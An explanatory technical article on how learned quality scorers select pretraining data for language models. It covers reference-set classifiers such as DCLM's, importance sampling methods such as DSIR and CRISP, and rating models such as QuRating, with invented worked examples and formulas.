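# Learned quality scorers for pretraining data: DataMan and its relatives, what they reward and what they miss

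## Where a quality scorer sits in building a training corpus

A quality scorer is a learned model that gives each document a number, which the builders of a language model use to decide whether, or how often, to train on that document. Language models learn mostly from web pages. The web holds far more text than any model can use, and much of it is advertising, menus, copies and filler, so builders have to choose what to include. For many open models from 2025 and 2026, builders made a good part of that choice using a small scorer.

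### Pretraining and its two yardsticks

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage in making a language model. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely next time. The token budget is the total number of tokens processed this way, including repeats, so a 1,000-token page used three times takes up 3,000 tokens. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a budget of 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Beam, a model from the company Reflection that anyone can download, was trained on 23.8 trillion, about 80 times as many. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the distinct text at 13.7 trillion tokens, so each token was used about 1.7 times on average.

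Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old test collection of English, which is roughly equivalent to choosing each word from twenty equally likely ones. Downstream performance means the model's scores on benchmark tasks. On one such task, supplying the missing last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76 percent right without seeing any worked examples.

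Benchmark scores and text prediction usually agree as measures of a model, but data selection is one exception. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text that a classifier had selected using a trusted collection. As the selection grew stricter, benchmark scores generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the trusted collection itself.

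### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, ending in December 2024. A program first extracted the readable text from each page's code, which gave 252.6 billion documents.

The Olmo team then filtered the pages with fixed, hand-written rules. It removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and pages without English text. About 15 percent of the documents, or 38.8 billion, remained.

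Removing duplicates cut the corpus by another three quarters. Two thirds of the documents entering this stage were exact copies. Later passes caught pages that differed only in a header or footer, and then repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more inside otherwise distinct pages. The team then ran its quality scorer on the 9.7 billion documents that were left. Deduplicating first saves money because the team doesn't pay to score copies of the same page. But it also discards a weak signal of quality, since the team acknowledged that pages with many copies tend to be somewhat better.

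The team sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, making 480 bins. They then selected data by choosing how much to take from each bin.

The last step is mixing, which means deciding how much of the corpus should come from web text, academic papers, code and other sources. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas that predict how well a model trained on a given mixture will do on each task. The final corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens was 76 percent web pages and 14 percent academic PDFs, with code, mathematics and encyclopedias making up the rest.

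Figures from *CuraWeb* (2026), another open web corpus, suggest that removing duplicates barely raises quality. The corpus's mean quality score was 0.300 after the builders removed near-copies and 0.302 after they removed pages with the same meaning. It rose to 0.436 after they filtered for value, and to 0.521 after a final round of weighted sampling. A higher average score does not necessarily mean that the corpus will produce a better model.

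### Why rules fall short, and why a large model cannot read everything

Rules can count symbols or repeated lines, but they can't measure whether a fluent page has any substance. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a web-data pipeline, distinguishes noise, which rules remove well, from "semantically weak content", which needs a trained classifier.

Rules also delete good pages. Reflection's engineers took the mathematics, code and science pages in Beam's final corpus and applied a widely used set of rules to them at the standard settings. The rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. Presumably pages full of equations fail tests that count ordinary words and symbols, much as garbage does. These deletions count as errors only insofar as Reflection was right to keep the pages. The problem may also be mostly confined to technical text. *Fine PT-PT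 Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, tried using a quality classifier to exempt good pages from the rules and ended up with only 0.4 percent more documents.

A large language model could judge pages far better than a rule can, but it needs much more computation. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation of training it on the same text. After deduplication, Reflection had 52.7 trillion tokens of English and technical web text. Having a model of Beam's size read all of it in full would have taken nearly three quarters of the computation of Beam's entire pretraining run, and the scoring would have to be repeated every time somebody improved the model's instructions.

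So the large model labels only a sample, and a small classifier trained on those labels scores the rest. For Beam's English text, the sample was several hundred thousand of the 97 billion documents left in the crawl after exact copies were removed, or a few per million.

Even among small scorers, size affects how much computing time scoring takes. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a model for phones and other small devices, estimates that a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 hours of GPU time to score 15 trillion tokens. The project instead used fastText, a much simpler model that works on words and short word sequences and scores the same text in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU.

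### How scoring developed

The first widely used quality scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. *CCNet* (Wenzek et al., 2019) trained a simple language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and used it to score every web page in that language. It then split each language's pages into equal thirds, called the head, middle and tail, with the pages most like Wikipedia in the head. Journalism and other well-written prose generally landed in the head, but the tail also held valid text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. For that reason, *CCNet* did not delete any pages based on their scores.

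For GPT-3, OpenAI deleted web pages using a classifier trained to recognize pages similar to a set of reference collections. Filtering and deduplication reduced Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. The filter drew a new random threshold for each page, so some low-scoring pages got through. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) gives the rule, which is to keep a page if τ > 1 − score, where τ is a random number from a Pareto distribution (mostly small values, occasionally a large one) and a setting α controls how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open corpus of the same name, reused the method and reports that the filter kept 59 percent of pages at α = 1, 24 percent at α = 3 and 6 percent at α = 9. It used α = 3 because that gave the desired amount of text.

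GPT-3's successors mostly kept the classifier, often with Wikipedia and books as the trusted text. Two scorers appeared in 2024, and much subsequent work either uses them or compares itself against them. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes the FineWeb-Edu classifier as scoring pages for educational value, based on a large model's annotations, and the DCLM classifier as separating instruction-like text from ordinary web text.

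These two represent the two main families of quality scorer. A reference-set classifier learns to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, and its score is the estimated probability that a page belongs with the trusted collection. A rating model learns to reproduce the quality ratings that a large language model, its teacher, gave to sample documents. DataMan (2025) is a rating model that rates documents on fourteen criteria.

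### Five pages and their scores

Both kinds of scorer produce a number, which has no effect on the corpus until someone decides how to use it. The following example uses five invented pages, each 1,000 tokens long, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Page | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Top 40 percent | Chance of survival, random bar (α = 3) | Copies under a repeat schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
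| Lecture notes on photosynthesis | 0.94 | keep | keep | 84% | 3 |
| Forum answer on bleeding a radiator | 0.71 | keep | keep | 47% | 1 |
| Local news report of a council meeting | 0.52 | keep | drop | 31% | 1 |
| Chatty holiday blog | 0.23 | drop | drop | 18% | 0 |
| List of shopping keywords | 0.04 | drop | drop | 13% | 0 |

A threshold keeps every page above a fixed score, so the amount of text it keeps depends on how high the scorer's scores tend to be. If all five scores were halved, the same threshold would keep nothing, even though the order of the pages would not change. Top-k selection avoids this by taking the highest-scoring pages until it reaches the wanted amount of text, so only the order matters. But whether a page is kept then depends on the other pages in the pool. If five more sets of lecture notes were added, all scoring above 0.9, the radiator answer would drop out of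 the top 40 percent even though its text was the same.

Weighted sampling turns the score into a probability or a number of copies. GPT-3's random bar gives each page a probability. In the form of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero, the chance that τ exceeds a value x is 1/(1 + x)^α, so a page with score s survives with probability 1/(2 − s)^α, which gives the percentages in the table. Even the keyword list has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. The last column shows another version of weighted sampling, which fills a 5,000-token budget from only three of the five pages. A strict top-k rule can leave too few tokens to fill the same budget. As Nait Saada and colleagues point out, keeping a fraction k of the pool leaves only that fraction of its tokens to train on, so training on more requires repeating some of them.

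### What builders do with the scores now

The examples here all come from open corpora and openly documented models. Makers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their data.

The simplest use of a quality scorer is filtering. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used top-k selection. Its web pages came from the top tenth of a deduplicated pool ranked by a fastText classifier, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of whether one can tell which texts a model was trained on. The MiniCPM4 team used a threshold instead and left it at the default of 0.5 to avoid tuning it. Reflection's method varied by subject. For English pages, it used a threshold that removed 55 percent of the tokens left after rule-based filtering, reducing them from 14.9 trillion to 6.7 trillion. For code, it counted a low score against a page only when there was another warning sign, and for mathematics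 it used no scorer.

With Olmo 3, the Allen Institute moved from filtering pages to repeating the best ones. When its team drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion, taking the best quarter once did worse than taking several copies of the top 5 percent and filling the remainder with single copies of other good pages. An example curve in *Olmo 3* drops the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times, the most the team allowed. Reflection adopted a milder version, keeping the best nine of twenty tiers and capping repetition at about two copies. By its own measurements, sampling those nine tiers evenly would have taken roughly 10 percent more computation to reach the same result.

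Other builders repeat text that someone else has scored. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron-CC, a family of web datasets already sorted into quality tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web data from Nemotron-CC and sets a number of passes for each source, with zero for those tried and rejected. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trains the Loopie models on four passes through a high-quality Nemotron-CC subset of about 570 billion tokens, because earlier experience had shown that this can beat a single pass over more text of lower average quality. Using a ready-made ranking is convenient, but it also carries any errors in NVIDIA's scorers into other developers' models.

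The third use is ordering the data so that the better text comes last. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron 3 models in two phases, first on a mixture that favors variety and then on one that favors quality. The switch has come earlier with each larger model: after 94 percent of training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), 80 percent in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and about 75 percent, or 15 trillion of 20 trillion tokens, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

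The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage tightened its filter in steps. Pretraining began on broad, noisy text with only a light filter. Later phases kept roughly the top 50 percent of pages by educational value, and then the top 35 percent. The software applied each cut-off as it loaded the data, so Upstage didn't need a separate copy of the corpus for each phase. Solar Open matched a comparable model's results on English benchmarks with about half as many tokens. It is hard to say how much the scorer contributed to that result, because Upstage also raised the share of machine-written text from 10 to 64 percent over the same phases.

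## Classifiers that compare pages with a trusted reference set

The builder of a reference-set classifier chooses a collection of text to trust and doesn't have to define quality. Nearly all the judgment goes into choosing the collection. But the highest-scoring pages are often not the most typical of that collection.

### Training and applying the classifier

These classifiers first turn each document into numbers. FastText learns a short list of numbers for each word, and optionally for each pair of neighboring words, then averages the lists over the document. The alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a whole passage, so that similar passages get similar lists. *The data-quality illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, used the embedding model Sentence-BERT, which produces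 384 numbers per document.

The builder then takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Nait Saada and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The builder scores a sample of the pool to find the cutoff for, say, the top 10 percent or the top 1 percent, then scores the whole pool and keeps the pages above the cutoff.

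The pool was RedPajama-V2, about 32 trillion tokens of web text. Even the top 1 percent of the pool is roughly 320 billion tokens, and the main test models trained on only 8 billion. No model had to train on a page twice, so repetition can't explain the differences between them.

The pool sample, which supplies the negative examples, is random web text and includes some good pages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that a random sample of its crawl is mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". The method can tolerate some good pages among the negative examples, as long as that kind of page is rarer in the pool than in the reference set.

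A classifier will also pick up on any difference between the two samples, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca, a set of questions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has shorter documents than RedPajama, and the classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained on it favored short pages. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when they drew similarly short examples from the pool. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes another possible source of length bias, in fastText itself. The software adds an end marker to each training document and can learn to treat the marker as evidence for or against quality. The marker has more influence in a short document, which has fewer words to dilute it, so short pages as a group can move up or down the ranking.

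### The DCLM classifier

The best-known classifier of this kind comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a testbed for choosing training data. DCLM fixed a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a set of training recipes and 53 benchmark tasks, so that researchers could compare datasets without also changing the model.

Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and responses for training assistants. The rest came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They paired each question with its top-voted answer, and used only threads with at least three comments and a best answer scoring at least five points. The negatives were random web pages that had already passed hand-written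 rules.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this makes the reference set mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, whereas earlier builders used encyclopedias and books. Li and colleagues also tested the older choices. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 138 billion tokens. The Core score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

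| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's) | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to, had served as the reference set for *The Pile*. A run with no classifier, apparently at the same settings, scored 38.3. If the runs are comparable, all three older reference sets did worse than that, and even the question-and-answer set barely improved on it at the 20 percent cut-off. The benefit depended on both the reference set and the strictness of the cut-off.

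Li and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pages. Their fastText model used single words and pairs of neighboring words, and dropping the pairs lowered the score by one point. In a separate comparison on models with 1.4 billion parameters, this simple scorer also beat more elaborate ones. It scored 30.2, compared with 29.0 for a perplexity filter, 28.6 for asking a language model whether each page was suitable, and 27.5 for no filter. A linear classifier on top of embeddings scored 27.2. Nait Saada and colleagues later studied the same general design with a different embedding model, so their findings may not carry over to fastText in every detail.

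With a better learning rate, the classifier's advantage on the 7-billion-parameter model grew to 4.4 points (44.1 against 39.7). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 25.5 percent, about what guessing gives, to 38.3 percent. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some code and mathematics, reached 64 percent, the best result in 2024 for a model with public training data. Li and colleagues also searched the training pages for MMLU questions and answer options, removed those they found, and retrained a model. It scored 52.7 percent, compared with 51.8 percent without the removal, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the gain.

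Those models are now far behind current ones, but the scorer is still in use. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) runs it alongside nine others and defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, itself a proxy for benchmark performance. Researchers have also compared it with DataMan and used its score as a reward for models that rewrite text.

### What an ideal classifier ranks by

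Suppose the classifier is as good as it can possibly be. Write p_ref(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_pool(x) for the probability of drawing it from the pool. Training uses equal numbers from each, so before looking at a document, the chance that it came from the reference set is one half. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal score:

s(x) = ½ p_ref(x) / [½ p_ref(x) + ½ p_pool(x)] = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)]

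Let r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x), the number of times more common document x is in the reference set than in the pool. With equal samples from each, an ideal classifier's score is s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)). This score rises with r(x), so the classifier ranks documents by r(x). Unequal samples would change the scores but not the ranking. A kind of text can make up most of the reference set and still rank low if it is also common in the pool.

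Take an invented case with three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Worked answers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| Chat | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Half of the reference set is prose, but worked answers have the highest score. They make up exactly 5 percent of the pool, so keeping the top 5 percent leaves only worked answers. The next table shows how the mix changes as the kept share shrinks to that point, with ties within a kind broken at random. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference mix, which is the extra prediction loss a model would have on the reference set if it had learned the kept mix perfectly.

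| Selection | Prose | Worked answers | Chat | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.73 |
| Top 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Top 30% | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.07 |
| Top 25% | 80% | 20% | 0% | infinite |
| Top 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Sampling in proportion to r | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |

At first, stricter selection brings the mix closer to the reference set because it removes surplus chat. Past a certain point, it removes kinds of text that the reference set contains, and the match gets worse. The divergence is infinite in this example because a model that perfectly learned a mix without chat would give chat a probability of zero. Real models never assign exactly zero, so their loss would probably climb instead of jumping.

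News shows the same effect in practice. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the DCLM recipe, examined its strangest scores, and found well-formed news articles among the pages it scored very low. The paper suggests this may be because web crawls are full of news, while OpenHermes and ELI5 contain hardly any. This explanation fits the ratio, which has a low numerator and a high denominator for news, so even a well-edited article gets a poor score.

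### Importance sampling uses the same ratio differently

The last row of the table is importance sampling, which draws documents at random with probability proportional to r instead of keeping everything above a cut-off. Each kind of text's share of the sample is then its pool share multiplied by r, which equals its share of the reference set: 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50 for prose, 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 for worked answers, and 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20 for chat.

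Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, turned this into a practical method, DSIR. Their program sorts the words and neighboring word pairs of each document into 10,000 buckets and counts them. For each bucket, it estimates the ratio of its frequency in the reference set to its frequency in the pool. It multiplies the ratios for all the words and pairs in a document to get the document's weight, then draws documents by weight without replacement. Selecting 100 million documents from The Pile took 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

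A classifier can also supply the weights, because s = r / (1 + r) rearranges to r = s / (1 − s). A worked answer that scores 0.857, for example, has a ratio of 6. Nait Saada and colleagues contrast the two methods by describing importance sampling as a ranking on p_ref alone. That fairly describes the selected text, in which each document appears about as often as it would in the reference set. But importance sampling weights each pool document by the same ratio that the classifier uses. The methods differ in that importance sampling draws documents according to their weights, while the classifier method keeps those above a threshold.

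DSIR's importance sampling also favors short documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that DSIR adds one log-ratio for every word or word pair in a document, and that these are negative on average for typical web text, so the total falls as a document gets longer.

*Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents CRISP, a method that groups the pool into clusters of similar passages instead of counting words. It measures what share of the reference set falls into each cluster, then draws training text from the clusters in those shares. CRISP assumes that pool text and reference text in the same cluster are equally hard to predict, which is less likely to hold when clusters are large. But if the pool is split into millions of very small clusters, a small reference set has too few documents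 to estimate their shares. About 260,000 clusters worked best in most of the paper's experiments.

Which method gives better models seems to depend on the reference set. Xie and colleagues continued training RoBERTa on text selected for each of eight classification tasks, using the tasks' own unlabeled inputs as the reference. DSIR averaged 83.76, top-k selection by a classifier 83.65, and random text 82.58. The first two are effectively tied, since repeat runs on some of the tasks varied by several points. Sampling documents by the classifier's own s / (1 − s) gave 83.15, slightly worse than taking its top documents. With Wikipedia and books as the reference, though, DSIR beat GPT-3-style classifier selection by 2 to 2.5 points on a set of language-understanding tasks. Xie and colleagues suspect that the classifier added little there because The Pile had already been filtered with a similar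 one.

Grangier and colleagues found that sampling had a clearer advantage when the reference set consisted of exam questions from the target benchmark, with separate questions held back for testing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, CRISP raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.4 to 71.3 percent and also did better than a classifier that kept the top 2.5 percent of the pool. But targeting one task can hurt performance on another. When the reference set was a benchmark of reasoning about mathematics and code, ARC-Easy accuracy fell to 42.4 percent.

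### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction of the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether classifier selection gets more text like the reference set, as builders often describe it. They trained 350-million-parameter models on data selected with varying strictness, using several reference sets: OpenOrca, the DCLM pair of OpenHermes and ELI5, KnowledgePile (science), OpenWebMath (mathematics), and the ARC-Easy questions. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and how well it predicted the reference set.

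Accuracy generally rose as the selection grew stricter, except with OpenWebMath, where the strictest selections did worse, probably because they had become too specialized. But loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose again for every reference set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

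The invented example above has the same shape for the same reason. If a model learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would equal a constant that doesn't depend on the selection, plus the KL divergence between the reference set and the training text. Real models of this size learn far from perfectly, so a rise in loss doesn't measure that divergence exactly. Still, a selection that steadily approached KnowledgePile seems unlikely to make a model worse at predicting it.

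To see where the extra loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues scored KnowledgePile with the classifier and split it by score into ten equal parts. As selection of the web text grew stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The U shape was the average of these opposite trends. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference set too, and the resulting model was good at the part least like ordinary web text.

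This would help on benchmarks if the favored part were also the most exam-like, and two checks suggest that it is. Higher-scoring parts of KnowledgePile lay closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile also improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, whereas the same amount of training on the whole collection didn't.

Selection removes documents with low ratios, but among those it keeps, the ones that barely passed are the most overrepresented relative to the reference set. This follows from their own formula, which gives each kept document a weight of 1/r relative to the reference set and each discarded document a weight of zero. Their statement that selection gives more weight to reference documents far from the pool therefore needs qualifying. In the invented example, when the top 25 percent is kept, prose makes up 80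 percent of the selected data, compared with 50 percent of the reference set. Worked answers make up only 20 percent, compared with 30 percent of the reference set, even though they have the higher ratio. The highest-ratio text dominates only when the cut is very strict.

The researchers then ran CRISP on the same pool, using OpenOrca and ARC-Easy in turn as the reference set. With OpenOrca, the model trained on CRISP's selection predicted the reference set better than the one trained on the classifier's selection, but did worse on the benchmarks. With ARC-Easy, it did better on both. This fits the explanation that matching the reference set closely is the right goal when that set is the test. When the set is only a stand-in for the test, a classifier that discards much of it may select data closer to what the test measures. The comparison isn't clean, because CRISP also works with clusters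 rather than individual documents, so the results don't isolate the effect of sampling instead of cutting off low scorers.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with Xie and colleagues. Across eight selection methods, they found that models did better when the selected text was closer to the reference set, with a correlation of 0.82. Their reference sets for that result were the inputs of the tasks they used to test the models, so the result is equivalent to the ARC-Easy case.

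No reference set was best on every benchmark, although OpenHermes with ELI5 was a good all-round choice. Some builders now put benchmark questions in the reference set. The positive examples in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* include a multilingual version of MMLU. The results with ARC-Easy suggest that this will raise scores on similar exams, and CRISP's losses on other tasks suggest that it could lower scores elsewhere. *DataComp-LM*'s rules banned using test data this way.

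### Can selected web text beat the trusted text itself?

Most trusted collections are too small to train a large model on, so builders usually treat selected web text as a substitute. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the selected text can be better than the trusted text itself. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they call this finding "particularly striking", given how much effort goes into enlarging trusted collections.

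To test it, they needed a reference set large enough to train on, so they trained a classifier on OpenOrca and kept the top 20 percent of the web pool. They used that selection as the new reference set, trained a second classifier to tell it from the pool, and kept the top 1 percent by the new scores. A model trained on the 20 percent selection reached 50.1 percent accuracy, and one trained on the 1 percent selection under the same conditions reached 53.8 percent.

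The "reference set" here is a loosely filtered fifth of the web pool, not trusted text. The competing set is filtered twenty times more strictly, and stricter filtering alone raised accuracy in most of the paper's earlier runs. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping 10 percent of the data instead of 20 percent, with the same classifier, added 2.3 points, although on a different set of benchmarks.

The new reference set is the top fifth of the pool, so each document in it is exactly five times as common there as in the pool (a likelihood ratio of 5). An ideal second classifier would therefore give every document in the set the same score, 5/6, and every other document 0. Its top 1 percent would be a random sample of the reference set, and the two models should have done equally well.

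So the gain must come from the second classifier being less than ideal. A logistic regression can't sharply separate the top 20 percent from the rest. Its score keeps rising for documents further past the boundary, and because both classifiers use the same embeddings, the second probably ranks pages much as the first did. If so, the experiment mostly compares the top 20 percent with something near the top 1 percent of one ranking. It lacks a control model trained on the top 1 percent under the first classifier. If that model also reached about 53.8 percent, the second round would have added nothing.

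Retraining a classifier on its own selections may still be useful. *MiniCPM4* does this in several rounds, training each version on the positives and negatives chosen by the previous one, and reports better precision and stability. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also tried a classifier that used the highest-scoring part of its own corpus as positive examples. But the 50.1 and 53.8 figures don't show that filtering beats trusted text.

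Li and colleagues' mixing experiment offers better evidence for that claim, since it used text that people do treat as trusted. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, Stack Exchange and code. This raised the Core score by up to 2.2 points for weaker web corpora, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for web text that the DCLM classifier had selected. The experiment tested one mixture on a small model, and the added sources weren't the classifier's own reference set, but it shows that well-selected web text can do better without the usual trusted additions.

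### A test of quality that the ranking fails

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the classifier's score deserves the name "quality". They propose a test, which they call data-conditioning. Take a clean dataset and a dirty one. The clean one is better conditioned if a model trained on it predicts the *dirty* text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text does:

L(model trained on clean, dirty text) ≤ L(model trained on dirty, dirty text)

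Here L is the prediction loss. If training were perfect, a model trained on clean text could never have a lower loss on the dirty text than one trained on the dirty text itself, because training on the dirty text would find the best possible model for it. In practice, training is imperfect, and a model can learn the language faster from clean text.

The first test used datasets whose expected order was known, made by shuffling the tokens in a fraction of ordinary web documents. The datasets ranged from intact to fully scrambled, and the results mostly followed the expected order. Models trained on less scrambled datasets also predicted the more scrambled ones better, except that training on fully intact text didn't prepare a model for shuffled text. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although with more training data the advantage of clean text applied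 over a narrower range.

When the researchers used the OpenOrca classifier to make the series, models trained on higher-scoring text were no longer generally better at predicting lower-scoring text. When they split the pool into score bands, the middle bands beat both the bottom 30 percent and the top 5 percent. They suggest that the middle bands may be more varied, and they think the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

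This test is demanding for any scorer that changes the subject mix. A model trained on chemistry lessons, however good, is unlikely to predict holiday blogs better than a model trained on holiday blogs. Shuffled text is an easier case because the intact and scrambled documents cover the same subjects in the same words. If a scorer fails the test, its score isn't a general measure of cleanliness, but the high-scoring pages may still be better for a reader, or for a model that will be evaluated on science exams.

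The paper recommends using filtering mainly to remove bad text, not to find a small golden subset, and its later title makes the same point. The score bands support this, since a model trained on the top 5 percent predicted the rest poorly. The benchmark results suggest otherwise. If filtering helped only by removing noise, accuracy should level off once the noise was gone, but with most reference sets it kept rising as the selection narrowed, and the model trained on the top 1 percent beat the one trained on the top 20 percent.

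## Small models trained to copy a large model's ratings

Unlike a reference-set classifier, a rating model starts from a written definition of good text, which its builder gives to a large language model as instructions. Anyone can read this definition and dispute it. But the final scores also depend on how well the large model applies the definition and how well a much smaller model copies the large model's ratings.

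### The recipe and where errors enter

To build such a scorer, developers write the definition of quality as a prompt, have a large model use it to rate a sample of documents, train a small model on those ratings, and run the small model over the whole pool. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024.

The definition of quality given to the large model can be wrong for the purpose, and small changes in wording can shift its ratings. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in prompts about writing style, the word "beautiful" favored literary texts while "polished" favored academic ones. Asking for "facts and trivia" instead of facts alone made the large model lean toward niche topics and fictional worlds.

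The teacher can also misapply a sound definition. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three people rate each of 100 web pages using the prompt behind the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, on a scale of 0 to 5. That gap is probably larger than usual, because the study used pages whose classifier scores had risen most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. The raters were also master's students, who may be stricter than other people.

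The training sample also has gaps because commercial teacher models refuse to rate some documents. Content filters blocked about 4,300 of the 250,000 text pairs that Wettig and colleagues submitted. Idahl and colleagues had the same problem and labeled some of the refused documents by hand. Without such labels, the small model gets little guidance on the kind of page that a builder might most want to judge carefully.

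The small model adds copying errors to any mistakes in the large model's ratings. Builders usually measure the copying errors by holding back some of the large model's ratings from training and checking whether the small model reproduces them. This test can't detect the large model's own mistakes, because a small model that copied all of them would get a perfect score.

Finally, the small model may have to score text in the pool that is unlike anything in the sample, or much longer. The QuRating scorer learned from excerpts of at most 512 tokens, so Wettig and colleagues split longer documents into pieces of that size and averaged the scores. A document with one good chapter can still get a low average if the rest is dull.

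### QuRating: asking which of two texts is better

Wettig and colleagues doubted that a language model could grade a single text reliably, so they had the teacher compare texts in pairs. They used four criteria:

- writing style
- facts and trivia
- educational value, such as clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning
- required expertise, meaning how much a reader must already know

The teacher was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each criterion, Wettig and colleagues first tested it on pairs of texts with an obvious answer, such as a featured Wikipedia article against a spam message for writing style. Its choices matched theirs at least 97 percent of the time on three criteria and 92 percent on facts and trivia. They then had it judge 250,000 pairs on every criterion, which cost a total of $2,820. GPT-3.5 tended to favor a text because of its position in the prompt, so they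 presented each pair in both orders and sampled several answers. They used the share of answers favoring a text as the teacher's confidence in that choice.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such choices into one scale. It gives each text a score s and assumes that the chance of text B beating text A depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

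Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent, and a lead of 3 to 95 percent.

Suppose that, among the invented pages from earlier, the teacher prefers the lecture notes to the forum answer 73 percent of the time and the forum answer to the holiday blog 88 percent of the time. If the blog's score is set at 0, the forum answer scores 2 and the notes score 3. The formula then predicts that the teacher will prefer the notes to the blog 95 percent of the time, although nobody has compared them.

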